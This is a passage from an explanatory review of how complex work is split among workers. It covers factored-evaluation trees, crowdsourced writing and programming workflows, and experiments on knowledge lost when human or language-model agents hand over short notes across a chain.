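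Isolation is safe only if the subquestions are fully self-contained. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on problems of this kind. Given enough data, a model that saw all the earlier work caught up with one that saw only the current subproblem, when both were tested on new problems like those in training. On problems only modestly longer, its accuracy collapsed, while the isolated model stayed accurate. The model that saw everything had learned shortcuts, such as copying an earlier number that happened to match the answer in training. Arithmetic subquestions are fully self-contained, but the claim about high-school activists was not, because its truth depended on text that the judge never saw.

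### Knowledge that nobody asks for

A common objection to factored cognition is that, in tasks like these, workers who see only part of the problem can miss important exceptions. People can rely on imperfect rules of thumb because they notice the exceptions when they come up. Suppose one worker has to find the cheapest week for a conference, and another, who is listing suitable halls, knows that the city's airport will be closed that week. In an ordinary team, the second worker would hear the date and mention the closure. In a tree, this worker answers the question about halls without ever hearing the date, so the plan fails even though both workers answered correctly.

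Defenders reply that a larger tree can include questions about what might go wrong with a plan or which exceptions apply to a rule. Participants in Mosaic tried some strategies with this aim. One was to ask the experts which parts of each answer were likely to mislead. Another, from Christiano and Saunders, was to begin by asking the experts what procedure the judge should use to decide. Neither was good enough on its own.

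The disagreement is largely about how much work checking takes. Checking every pair of answers in a tree of n answers for conflicts takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so the 42 subquestions of Ought's unfinished tree would need 861. These comparisons would catch only conflicts between two recorded answers, so they would miss the airport closure unless someone had asked about transport. Good general questions could greatly reduce the number of comparisons, but writing them requires some idea of where the surprises will be, which a worker with a narrow view lacks.

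The objection is weaker when only the judges are isolated. Ought's second expert had read the whole review and was there to point out anything the first expert had left out. In the tree about the banned film, the second expert had a chance to object but no way to express the point. Saunders and colleagues proposed letting rebuttals be claims in the expert's own words, with quotes and rebuttals of their own. This would have tested whether an informed critic can make up for the judges' narrow view, but Ought had already ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and gone on to build Elicit, a tool for forecasters (Ought 2020).

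## Crowd workers given tasks of a few minutes

Years before Ought's experiments, researchers in human-computer interaction began splitting up ordinary work for a more practical reason. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace, people do short, self-contained jobs called microtasks, such as labelling an image, typically for a few cents each. The researchers wanted to know whether these workers, who have little time and no commitment to a project, could together write an article or a computer program. Software decides what each worker sees and what happens to the result, unlike in the volunteer relay.

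### Writing an article from single facts

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University presented CrowdForge in 2011. It is based on MapReduce, a method for spreading a large computation across many computers. One worker divides the task into parts (the partition step), one or more workers handle each part (the map step), and another worker combines their results (the reduce step).

In one test, CrowdForge produced five short articles about New York City. For each article, one worker wrote an outline with about five section headings. For each heading, several others each submitted one fact with a link to its source, and another worker turned the facts into a paragraph. The software then joined the paragraphs. On average, an article took 36 tasks and cost $3.26.

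For comparison, eight people each wrote a whole article for $3.05. Their articles averaged 393 words, against 658 for the groups. Fifteen new workers rated each article on a five-point scale for use of facts, spelling and grammar, structure and personal preference. The group articles averaged 4.01 and the individual ones 3.75. An article on New York from the Simple English Wikipedia scored 3.95.

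The groups and the individuals were paid about the same, but the groups may have worked for many more minutes. Someone who earns $3.05 however long the job takes has a reason to stop early, while each payment to a group bought a definite piece of work. The difference of 0.26 points is also only borderline significant, based on 13 articles in all. The subject also suits this method, because a fact about the subway rarely depends on a fact about the city's history.

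The outline was the weak point because every later worker had to build on it, and one group article had a bad one. CrowdForge's designers tried to prevent this by having 20 people write outlines for an article on the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, then having 20 others each combine the best parts of three of them. Raters comparing an original outline with a merged one chose the merged one 61 per cent of the time. Merging helped mainly by removing the worst outlines. Seven of the 20 originals won at most 35 per cent of their comparisons, and no merged outline did that badly.

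In a second test, workers compared family cars. One worker listed what a suburban family would care about, another listed possible cars, and the two lists became the headings of a table. Others found facts for each cell and condensed them into a sentence. The table took 54 tasks and cost $3.70. The designers could not get anyone to make such a table alone, even for more money than the whole group received. This shows that splitting a job can attract workers who would otherwise refuse it, but one person might still have been able to do it.

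The hardest test was to turn a research paper from the journal *Science* into a news story. The paper was about how social influence affects which songs become popular. The designers worked with two journalists to divide a typical science story into parts, such as an opening, a description of the research and a quotation from an expert. They first gave workers the paper and asked for the most important thing a general reader should know. This was too much for one microtask, so they gave workers only the abstract, along with another abstract and its news opening as an example. The whole procedure took 262 contributions from workers and cost about $100.

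Raters, including a journalist and the paper's first author, gave the openings between 1.25 and 6.25 points out of 7. The descriptions of the research scored lower, from 1.8 to 4.4. All of the texts left out one of the paper's main findings, that it was very hard to predict which songs would succeed. The paper's author pointed out that many professional reporters had missed this too, so splitting the work may not have caused the omission. But much of the thinking about the whole story came from the designers and journalists, who had no time limit and tried several versions of the plan.

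### Editing with unreliable workers

Splitting can also limit the damage a careless worker does. In *Soylent*, Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) described an add-on for Microsoft Word that sends passages to Mechanical Turk workers for shortening or proofreading. They estimated that about 30 per cent of the results of such open-ended tasks are poor. Some workers do as little as possible. One corrected a single letter in a paragraph full of mistakes. Others do too much, like the worker who replaced "dominant" with ten synonyms in a row.

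Soylent therefore divides the work into three stages, called find, fix and verify. To shorten a paragraph, ten workers first mark passages that could be shorter, and the software keeps those marked by at least a fifth of them. Five other workers see each remaining passage within its paragraph, but may rewrite only that passage. Five more vote to remove rewrites that contain errors or change the meaning. Because the workers who rewrite passages don't choose them, they can't pick only the easiest. The software can also identify which rewrites are alternatives to one another.

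In a test on five texts, Soylent shortened them to between 78 and 90 per cent of their original length. The median working time, added up over the three stages, was just under two minutes per paragraph, and waiting for workers to accept the tasks added about 18 minutes. The total labour was much greater than two minutes because several people worked at every stage. The average cost was $1.41 per paragraph.

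The voting helped only modestly. Of 126 suggested cuts, 37 were ungrammatical. The voters removed 19 of these, along with 15 grammatical ones, so the ungrammatical share fell from 29 to 20 per cent. The workers did better at proofreading. In another five texts, they found 33 of 49 errors and corrected 29, while Word's checker found 15. Bernstein and colleagues did not compare the crowd with one careful editor, so it is unclear whether three stages are better than paying one person more.

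Some mistakes came from the splitting itself. One technical sentence listed two parts of a key, each with a description followed by its name in brackets. Two workers edited the list, and both could read the whole paragraph but couldn't see what the other was doing. One cut the name from one item, and the other cut the description from the other item. Either cut would have been reasonable if made to both items, but together they left the two items mismatched.

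### Letting the workers make the plan

CrowdForge and Soylent rely on a sequence of steps that someone designed beforehand, while Turkomatic leaves the planning to the crowd. According to *Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2021), 1cademy's study notes on Turkomatic, a worker first says whether someone could do the task for a fixed price. If so, another worker does it. If not, the next worker divides it into two or more easier subtasks, each of which goes through the same steps. When all the parts are complete, workers merge them into one answer. The notes also describe separate checks that determine whether any work needs repeating.

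This tree is much like Ought's, but has a price limit instead of a time limit. It removes the need for a designer, but the results were mixed. According to 1cademy, workers had trouble planning without supervision. They succeeded on a wider range of tasks when the researchers recruited more knowledgeable people and let the person who posted the task correct the plan as it developed.

A likely reason is that dividing a task well requires understanding all of it, which can take longer than any of the resulting subtasks, and so longer than a microtask allows. When the person who posted the task repairs the plan, someone who understands the whole task is again doing the hardest part.

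### Microtasks compared with whole tasks

In the experiments above, splitting changed several things at once, including who did the work and how much they earned per piece. *Break It Down* (Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, 2015) tested the effect of splitting more directly by comparing whole tasks with microtasks for arithmetic, sorting and transcription. The microtasks took longer in total, but people did better work and found them more pleasant. Splitting the tasks may also have made interruptions less harmful.

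Sorting shows how splitting a task can add time. A person who ranks 20 photographs can look at them all at once and put the obviously best ones first. If workers compare only two photographs at a time, even the most efficient procedure can need 62 comparisons. Each comparison is easy, which helps explain why quality rises, and a worker who is interrupted between comparisons has nothing to remember.

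These three tasks are close to the best case for splitting, because each part has a clear answer and a fixed rule combines the parts. The results show that even then splitting can take longer, and that the extra time can improve accuracy. A task whose parts have to be consistent with one another is a much harder test of splitting.

### Programming one behaviour at a time

The parts of a program depend on each other, so a crowd cannot simply write them separately and join them up. In *Crowdsourced Behavior-Driven Development*, Aghayi, LaToza and colleagues (2019) built a platform called Crowd Microservices to deal with this. A microservice is a small program that does one job within a larger web application, such as storing a user's to-do list. The client first lists the functions the program needs, giving each one's name, inputs, output and a description of what it should do.

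A microtask covers one behaviour of one function, such as rejecting a date in the wrong format. The worker sees the function's description, its existing code and its tests, but not the rest of the program. Within 15 minutes, the worker has to:

- choose a behaviour from the description that nobody has implemented yet;
- write a test for it;
- write the code;
- run the tests, fix any problems and submit the result.

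Another worker then reviews the submission and gives it one to five stars. If it gets three or fewer, the platform creates a microtask to fix the problems the reviewer described. Otherwise, the platform creates one to continue work on the function, until somebody marks it complete.

Workers who need a function that does not exist yet can write a description of it, and the platform passes the job to someone else. Until that person writes it, they test their own code with a stub, a stand-in that returns the answer the finished function should give.

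Workers on Crowd Microservices have several aids that the volunteers in Ought's relay lacked. They read a written description instead of a long set of notes, the platform generates the next job, and the tests run in seconds. A second person also reviews the work and may notice what the tests miss.

Even so, debugging caused trouble here too. In early trials, Aghayi and colleagues let workers submit only code without errors. Many workers spent the full 15 minutes trying to fix a problem and lost their work when time ran out. The researchers then let workers submit unfinished code and get comments on it.

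In the main trial, nine workers built a microservice for a to-do list over two sessions of 150 and 120 minutes, but only five returned for the second. They completed 350 microtasks, half of which were reviews. Writing code for a behaviour typically took about four minutes and reviewing it about three. The finished program passed 27 of 34 tests the workers had not seen, and four of the seven failures came from one missing condition.

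The work took 31.5 hours of labour and produced 216 lines of program code and 397 lines of tests. Nobody wrote the same program alone, so the trial did not measure the slowdown from splitting the work. It was also a weak test of whether a crowd can design a program, because the client's description had already specified 12 of the 13 functions and the workers invented only one.

### Crowds against programmers working alone

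In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, Aghayi and LaToza compared developers working alone with crowds doing microtasks. They recruited 28 developers with a median of four years' programming experience and randomly assigned 14 to work alone and 14 to two crowds of seven. Everyone had 205 minutes to work on the same program, a microservice for an online shop, and earned $20 an hour.

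The lone developers used their usual programming tools and could see the whole existing 2,035-line project. They chose jobs from a list of nine. The crowds used Crowd Microservices, where each person saw one function at a time. Aghayi and LaToza then ran 39 hidden tests, one for each behaviour the finished program should have.

| | Working alone | Crowd of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours completed, out of 39 | 5.3 | 29.5 |
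| Behaviours per person per hour | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Minutes to first line of code | 52 | 39 |
| Minutes to first completed task | 164 | 44 |
| Code quality, out of 5 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

The most striking difference is in the time to the first completed task, partly because crowd workers' first tasks were smaller. Their first microtask contained seven lines of code on average, compared with 51 for a lone developer's first job. The time to the first line is a fairer measure of how long workers took to get oriented, and by that measure the crowd was only 13 minutes faster. Lone developers spent time setting up the project and finding their way around the code, while crowd workers spent some of theirs learning an unfamiliar platform.

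Seven people completed about 5.6 times as much as one, so each behaviour took about 1.25 times as much labour. (Aghayi and LaToza calculated a factor of 1.3 from the rounded hourly rates.) This is a small increase in labour for getting the program almost six times sooner, and far less than the slowdowns that the relay's results suggest.

It is probably too low, because the budgets were not equal. A crowd had about 24 hours of labour and a lone developer had less than three and a half. Lone developers spent an average of 45 minutes between opening their first job and writing their first line, and with 24 hours they would have to do this only once. If they then kept up the pace of their remaining 160 minutes, they would complete 29.5 behaviours in just under 16 hours, which makes the slowdown about 1.5. Crowd workers would also gain from longer sessions, so the true figure could be lower.

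Two other differences favoured the crowds. They started with the name, inputs and output of each function, which the lone developers had to write themselves. The lone developers also worked over a remote connection, which disrupted some of them. However, each crowd wrote an average of 775 lines of tests, while only one lone developer wrote any, so part of the crowds' extra labour went into useful work that the count of behaviours leaves out.

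Much of the rest went into rework. Only 54 per cent of the code that crowd workers submitted was still there at the end. The crowds completed 2.3 behaviours per person per hour if each is counted when it was added, almost twice the rate in the finished program. The final rate was lower because workers later replaced, repeated or broke what others had done, not because individuals were slow. Workers also spent about 40 per cent of their time on things other than microtasks, such as skipping jobs, answering questions and taking breaks.

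Four experienced developers scored the programs' quality without knowing which ones the crowds had written. The difference in scores was not statistically significant, but with only two crowd programs, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

Aghayi and LaToza also did not count the hours they spent writing the task descriptions. They mention an industrial project in which two people spent two weeks on analysis and design before six crowd workers spent four weeks writing the program. That is 4 person-weeks of preparation for 24 of crowd work. Any team would have needed some of that preparation, so not all of it was due to splitting the work.

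### Finding a bug by vote

Bugs are harder to divide up than new functions, as the relay's 41-player chain showed. In *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization*, Adriano and van der Hoek (2016) instead had many people look at the same code independently and counted their votes, so nobody had to hand over a partial search.

One study used eight real bugs from open-source Java programs, each within a single method (a named block of code) of 7 to 78 lines. Software generated 129 questions from templates, such as whether the condition between two given lines might be related to the failure. Workers saw the method, a test it failed and the error message. Twenty people answered each question, and 497 people took part after passing a short programming test.

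The questions with the most "yes" answers pointed to all eight bugs. A developer following them would have to read 43 of the 211 lines, ten of which were faulty. Adriano and van der Hoek chose the cut-off for "most" after seeing the answers, so it might not work as well on new bugs.

The 2,580 answers took about six minutes each on average, which comes to more than 260 hours of work, or about 33 hours per bug. Most of this work was unnecessary, since the first answer to each question was enough to locate seven of the eight bugs. Even one answer per question would take more than an hour and a half per bug, in methods short enough to print on two pages. Adriano and van der Hoek did not test how long one programmer would need.

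The longer the method, the larger the share of workers who quit because the task was too difficult, even though each question was about only a few lines. The questions were not self-contained, because a worker has to know what the whole method is supposed to do to say whether a line causes a failure. Adriano and van der Hoek deliberately left out bugs that involve several methods, where this problem would be worse.

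### When the plan has to change

In the jobs that went well in these experiments, workers could do one part without knowing how the others would turn out, and someone could check the result quickly. This was true of the work on facts for a city guide, spelling mistakes and tests for badly formatted dates. It was less true of the news story, because a good opening depends on what matters most in the whole paper.

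Plans that turn out to be wrong are even harder to handle. Suppose a worker on Crowd Microservices finds that a function lacks an input it needs. The worker cannot safely add the input, because other functions that the worker cannot see may already use this one. The worker reports the problem, work on the function stops, and the client has to sort it out. This is manageable for one missing input, but if the early work shows that the whole design is wrong, nobody in the crowd can see enough of the program to replace it. Aghayi and colleagues acknowledge having no method yet for requirements that change partway through.

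Commercial platforms deal with this by paying someone to keep track of the whole project. On TopCoder, where programmers compete to complete software tasks that often take days, an experienced member called a copilot divides up the project, writes the task descriptions and answers questions. *Tasks Decomposition Approaches in Crowdsourcing Software Development* (Khanfor, 2023) looks at whether splitting projects by technical layer or by feature works better, but its six TopCoder projects are too few to tell, especially since they differed in many other ways.

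Retelny, Bernstein (who had earlier led the work on Soylent) and Valentine made a more general criticism in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017). They followed 22 workers in six online teams building web applications according to a fixed sequence of tasks. The sequence helped people coordinate, but it often kept them from changing course when they ran into problems. The researchers argued that complex work always requires such changes, because people learn what a task involves only by doing it. If so, designing a better workflow in advance will not solve the problem.

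Six case studies cannot rule out that some workflow would be enough. A workflow can include steps for revising the plan, as Turkomatic's does to some extent. But Turkomatic also shows how difficult revising a plan is for workers who each see only a small piece of the task.

Researchers have responded by giving workers larger roles. In 2014, Retelny and colleagues introduced flash teams, which bring together experts such as designers and programmers from online marketplaces and use software to manage the handoffs between them. The researchers reported that these teams needed about half the working time of self-managed teams. The stages of the work were still largely set in advance. Flash organisations, introduced in 2017, add managers and a hierarchy, and let any member propose changes to the plan, much as programmers propose changes to shared code. Such groups have designed products and developed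 software and games.

Flash organisations address the criticism of fixed workflows, but they drop the short time limit on each worker. Members can stay long enough to understand the project, and they talk to each other. Their success shows that strangers can organise complex work online, but it isn't evidence that people with a few minutes each could do the same.

Language models have since replaced the workers in some of these procedures. *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?* (2023), by Tongshuang Wu and colleagues, describes how students rebuilt several crowd workflows with models. The results varied a lot with the skills each subtask needed and how well the students understood what the models could do. Today's models are much stronger and can proofread a document or write a short city guide in a single turn, so a useful repeat, as with the relay, would need jobs too large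 for one worker.

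## Chains that pass on a short note

The volunteers in Ought's relay inherited all the notes and code that earlier players left. In most of the experiments below, a worker inherits only a short message and restarts the task from the beginning. This limit makes it easier to measure how much knowledge gets from one worker to the next.

### Players with two lives

Tessler, Madeano and colleagues organised 80 people into ten chains of eight for *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (2021). Each person played ten simple video games in which coloured squares move around a grid. The players knew the controls but had to discover the goals and dangers. In one game, the player must fetch a key and reach a door without touching any monsters, but all three look like plain squares.

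Each player had two attempts at each game and then wrote a message for the next player. The text box already held the message they had received, which they could edit, extend or delete. Part of each player's bonus depended on how well the next player did. A typical session took 47 to 57 minutes, so each player's time budget was about five minutes per game, including reading and writing messages.

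The first players won almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each generation won about 1.5 more than the one before. Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people from an earlier study who had played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain got as far as the average individual in about as many lives, so by this measure the handoffs caused no visible loss.

The comparison is rough, because the two groups were recruited on different platforms and paid differently. It counts lives, so it leaves out the time chain players spent on messages. On the other hand, each new player in a chain had to start at the first level, while the individuals could resume at the last level they reached. Tessler and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.87 between learning in chains and learning alone across the games. This shows that the same games were hard for both groups,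 but the correlation could be just as high if the chains had learned more slowly in every game.

The messages grew from a median of two sentences in the first generation to six in the eighth. Players who did well changed the message more than players who did badly, which helped protect the chains from weak players. Someone might fail the first level and pass the message on almost unchanged, and the next player could then complete the whole game. Concrete statements about how a game worked or what to do were associated with better results for the next player, while admissions of ignorance and extra length were not.

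### Advice that narrows the search

Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, repeated the experiment with computer players. A language model read and wrote the advice, and a separate program worked out the rules and planned the moves. Chains of ten players with two lives each improved in every game that the first player had not already mastered, but later players sometimes did worse than earlier ones in two of the games. One of these games can be won in two ways, and a message that described only one sometimes steered later players away from the other.

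Wrong advice had a similar effect. In a different game, one person and one computer player received a false warning that green blocks were dangerous. Neither touched the blocks in their first three attempts. Other players touched them about five times in that time, so they could learn that the blocks were harmless.

An experiment with a physical wheel shows that a chain can also improve a design without anyone understanding why. Students in chains of five moved weights along the wheel's spokes to make it roll down a track faster. Each had five tries and was given the previous person's last two designs with their speeds. The average speed rose from 124 to 146 metres an hour, close to the maximum of about 154, but the students' scores on a test of how the wheel worked did not rise.

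In a second set of chains, students could also pass on a theory of up to 340 characters. The wheels improved at about the same rate as in the first set, but the theories narrowed what people tried. Students who inherited the idea that weights belong near the axle mostly built balanced wheels. They understood that principle better than other students, but were worse at predicting the effect of an off-centre weight, which can help the wheel start faster. With only two principles to learn, the gain on one roughly cancelled out the loss on the other. A narrow theory could do more harm in a problem with many important factors.

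*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* describes a continuing disagreement among researchers about how much understanding matters. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* cites another experiment with the same set-up, where understanding did help improve the wheels. At least in the original experiment, people could copy a good design without knowing why it worked, because every player had the same wheel and track.

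### How much has to cross the handoff

A chain can in theory learn as much as one person who sees all the evidence. Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, modelled learners who estimate the probabilities of three outcomes. Each learner sees one new outcome and passes a belief to the next. In this task, a belief consists of three running totals, so a learner who passes on all three loses nothing.

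The researchers then limited how many bits each learner could pass to the next. Above about 10 bits, chains of 20 learners did almost as well as with perfect communication. Between 7.5 and 10 bits, many chains improved for a while and then stopped. Below about 7 bits, later learners did worse than a learner starting from scratch, because they treated a badly distorted message as evidence. Real workers could ignore a useless message, so the model probably overstates this harm.

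These learners know in advance what to count, but someone exploring an unfamiliar system does not know which observations will matter and may leave important ones out of the message.

### Worlds with hidden rules

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied this problem with language-model agents in 56 small text-based worlds. In each life, an agent repeatedly reads a screen and replies with up to five short actions. The life ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of moves (typically 33) or breaks a fatal rule. The agent does not know the goal, but a row of five marks shows its progress. Its score is the highest mark it reaches.

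One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials by being off, dim, bright or blinking. The first button starts a timed operation and earns the first mark. The second completes it, but only if the dials are set correctly and the agent has made one further move first. If the agent does not complete the operation within three moves, everything stops. Completing four operations earns all five marks. The agent has to infer all this from how the lamps respond and when its lives end.

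The rules stay the same from life to life, but the starting situation changes, so repeating a winning sequence of actions almost never works, unlike copying a fast wheel. Only knowledge of the rules carries over. The names on the screen are invented words, so a model cannot guess the rules from them.

For each world, Liu also had a designer's note that stated all the rules in at most 300 characters. DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, the weakest model in the study, reached the goal in 95.8 per cent of lives with this note and 0.6 per cent without it. The necessary knowledge therefore fits in 300 characters, but it has to be worded well. Several of the notes contained every rule and still failed this test until someone reworded them.

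### Six ways to play

Liu compared six conditions. In two, agents play single lives, to show how well a model does with no knowledge and with complete knowledge. In the other four, agents play eight lives in a row, with the same starting situations in the same order.

| Condition | What the player knows at the start of a life | What the writer of the note can read |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | Nothing | No note |
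| Relay | A 300-character note from the last player | The inherited note and the writer's own life |
| Compaction relay | A 300-character note from the last player | The same, plus the record of every earlier life |
| Record relay | The full record of all earlier lives | No note |
| Memory | Everything, because one agent plays all eight lives | No note |
| Oracle | The designer's note | No note |

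Relay and compaction relay differ only in what the note's writer can read. In both, a new agent plays each life with only a 300-character note. In relay, the writer has seen one life and a note that was based on an earlier note. In compaction relay, the writer can go back to the screens and actions of every life so far.

Record relay gives each new agent those screens and actions instead of a note. Any advantage over compaction relay must therefore come from not having to compress the record into 300 characters. Memory differs from record relay only in that the same agent keeps playing, with its earlier reasoning still in its context.

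If R, C, F and M are the average scores in relay, compaction relay, record relay and memory, the handoff loss splits into three parts:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R).

M − F is the drop in score from changing the agent, F − C the drop from compressing the record once, and C − R the drop from compressing it repeatedly. Liu measured the scores over the last four lives, after the agents had had time to learn. The agents have the same number of lives, but the memory agent uses more tokens because it carries a much longer text.

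### What the chains lost

All six models scored lower in relay than in memory:

| Model | Solo | Relay | Memory | Oracle | Share of gain lost | Memory lives that match eight relay lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% | 4.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% | 2.5 |
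| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% | 3.0 |

The share lost is the handoff loss divided by a model's total gain from its history, (M − R)/(M − S), where S is the solo score. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 2.45 marks from its history in memory and 0.64 fewer in relay, so it lost 26 per cent of its gain. The models that learned most from their own history did not always pass on the largest share. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna scored higher than GPT-6 Luna in memory but lost a larger share of its gain.

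For four of the six models, the eighth relay player did about as well as the memory agent did after four lives, so the chain needed about twice as many lives. For the other two models, it needed about three times as many. Players in Ought's relay spent much of their time reading. Here, reading the note used none of a player's moves, so the slowdown came entirely from missing information.

Counting only finished games would have hidden much of this. GPT-6.1 Sol showed a clear gap, reaching the goal in 57 per cent of late relay lives and 74 per cent of late memory lives. But GPT-6 Luna reached it in only 4 and 10 per cent, respectively, and most of the difference in what its agents had learned appeared in the lower marks.

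### Compressing once and compressing repeatedly

To find out where the loss came from, Liu ran all four sequences for three models, each on the ten worlds where that model had lost most. The figures are in marks:

| Model | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
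| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 |

Changing the agent did not measurably lower scores. A new agent that could read the full record did about as well as one that had played every life, and slightly better with GPT-6 Astra. The estimates are imprecise, and a drop of up to half a mark is still possible for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Repeated compression caused most of the loss for the two stronger models. When the writer could read the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70 per cent of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. They recovered only 40 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra, perhaps because a weaker model is also worse at summarising a long record.

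These percentages are probably somewhat too high. Liu chose the worlds where the measured loss was largest, and in some of them the relay had probably been unlucky, so new runs under any other condition would look better. On all 56 worlds, compaction relay recovered 0.39 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 0.64 marks, or about 61 per cent. On the 29 worlds that Liu ran for GPT-6 Astra, it recovered 0.45 of 0.54. The main finding therefore holds without the selection, although the effect for GPT-6.1 Sol is smaller.

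Compaction relay also requires more reading. Over seven handoffs, its writers read 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 records of a life, while relay writers read seven. Liu recommends storing the raw record outside the agent's working context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. This keeps the player's context short, but the writer still has to read the record, which will not fit in one context window if the project is long enough.

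### What the notes contained

Since the rules of each world are known, Liu could check the notes against them. The 56 worlds have 323 facts in total, such as what ends a life or the order in which to do things. A separate model read each note and answered a multiple-choice question about every fact, with "the note does not say" as one option, so each fact counted as right, wrong or absent.

GPT-6.1 Sol's relay notes correctly recorded 30 per cent of the facts after the first life and 50 per cent after the fifth, then stopped improving. Most of the other facts were missing rather than wrong, and a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14 per cent of the time. Liu concludes that chains are good at passing on a conclusion but poor at reaching one.

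Short notes seem to lose many facts over several handoffs. A correct fact was still correct in the next note 89 per cent of the time, but at that rate only 44 per cent of facts would survive seven handoffs unless a later worker rediscovered them. If 11 per cent of the correct facts are lost at each handoff and 14 per cent of the missing ones are gained, the share of correct facts levels off at about 14/(14 + 11) = 56 per cent, close to the level Liu observed. Some of the apparent loss may be grading error, since two grading models disagreed on about 9 per cent of judgements.

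GPT-6.1 Sol's notes on one world, whose rules take up 261 characters in the designer's note, show the difference the record makes. In relay, the model wrote down guesses about what had ended each life. In compaction relay, it found the rule and wrote it down within the same limit. In the world of dials and lamps, such a guess might be that the second button is deadly, while a useful note would explain how to read the lamps and set the dials before pressing it.

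The lamps also show why a writer needs to see several lives at once. Suppose one player finds that a dial setting works while its lamp is dim, and a later player finds that a different setting works while the lamp is blinking. Someone who sees both lives can start to work out the code. But the first player has no reason to think the lamp matters and may write down only the setting. The second player then inherits a setting that no longer works, with no clue why.

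On worlds where relay did badly, 65 per cent of the text in GPT-6.1 Sol's late notes described events from a single game, and only 16 per cent stated true general rules. On worlds without a loss, 48 per cent described events from a single game and 44 per cent stated true general rules. When the writer had the full record, the share of facts given correctly in the notes rose from 24 to 47 per cent on the worlds Liu graded, and for GPT-6 Astra from 40 to 54 per cent.

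### Longer notes and better instructions

A longer note partly makes up for not having the full record. On GPT-6.1 Sol's ten worst worlds, relay scored 1.65 marks with 300 characters, 2.48 with 600 and 3.83 with 1,500, but did not improve further with 3,000 (3.65). Compaction relay scored 3.47 with both 300 and 1,500 characters. A plausible explanation is that a longer relay note has room for unexplained observations, which a later player may be able to interpret. A writer who has the full record does not need to pass these on.

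Telling the writer what to include helped much less. Liu asked GPT-6.1 Sol to revise the inherited note instead of writing a new one, which raised the score only from 1.65 to 1.98. Asking for a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open lowered it to 1.57, and at 600 characters such a list scored 1.95, against 2.48 for an ordinary note. With 1,500 characters, Liu asked the writer to mark the rules it had verified and to record anything it could not explain. This scored 3.49, below the 3.83 for the plain request. Perhaps the writer failed to pick out the unexplained details that were worth the space.

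### Why the loss is largest at the edge of a model's ability

Handoffs lose almost nothing on easy worlds, because the first player or two can work out the rules and write them down. GPT-6.1 Sol's memory agent solved 13 worlds within two lives, and the average handoff loss on these was 0.03 marks. On the 20 worlds it solved in its third or fourth life, the average loss was 0.62 marks.

A model also loses little on a world it cannot learn even with its full history, because it has little to pass on. The worlds with machines, such as the one with dials and lamps, were too hard for the four weaker models, which scored 1.2 to 1.9 marks there in memory and lost 0.2 to 0.7 in relay. GPT-6.1 Sol could learn many of these worlds given enough lives, and lost 2.23 marks in relay. The weaker models lost the most on worlds about tools, care and trade, which were easy for the two strongest models.

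The pattern is less consistent within a single model. GPT-6 Astra's loss fell from 0.65 marks on worlds it solved in its third or fourth life to 0.56 on those it solved later or never, but GPT-6.1 Sol's rose to 1.01. That last group mixes worlds a model learned slowly with worlds it never learned, so it does not isolate the hardest ones. Still, the comparison between models suggests that a better model will continue to have the problem, losing less on today's tasks and more on harder ones that it has only just become able to learn.

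### Why the human chains did better

The human players in Tessler and colleagues' experiment learned about as fast in chains as alone, while Liu's agents needed two to three times as many lives in chains. The experiments differ in several ways that favoured the human chains, so this comparison does not show that people are better at passing on knowledge.

The games may be the most important difference. People playing with no advice won almost 20 levels with two lives per game, so they learned a lot within a single turn. Liu's agents also lost almost nothing on worlds they could learn in two lives. The human players returned to the same first level each time, so they could pass on a route or a trick for that layout, whereas Liu's agents always started in a new situation.

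The people also had two lives per turn instead of one, and no limit on message length. One of their messages ran to more than 400 characters. Raising GPT-6.1 Sol's limit from 300 to 600 characters increased its score by half, so the limit could explain part of the gap. Editing an inherited message instead of writing a new one probably matters less, since it helped GPT-6.1 Sol only a little.

The solo players also differed. Liu's memory agent keeps every screen and action word for word, whereas a person playing alone forgets most of the details and in effect plays from a summary. The human chains may therefore have matched the individuals partly because the individuals had lost information as well. Researchers could test this with the version of Liu's worlds that people can play, by giving people the same eight lives with and without a 300-character limit. Letting the solo players reread a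 full record of their earlier lives would show how much forgetting had hurt their performance.

### Summaries of summaries in working agents

Many agents in everyday use already work much like Liu's relay. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes how coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex use compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary, so each later summary draws on the one before. Codex shows users a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

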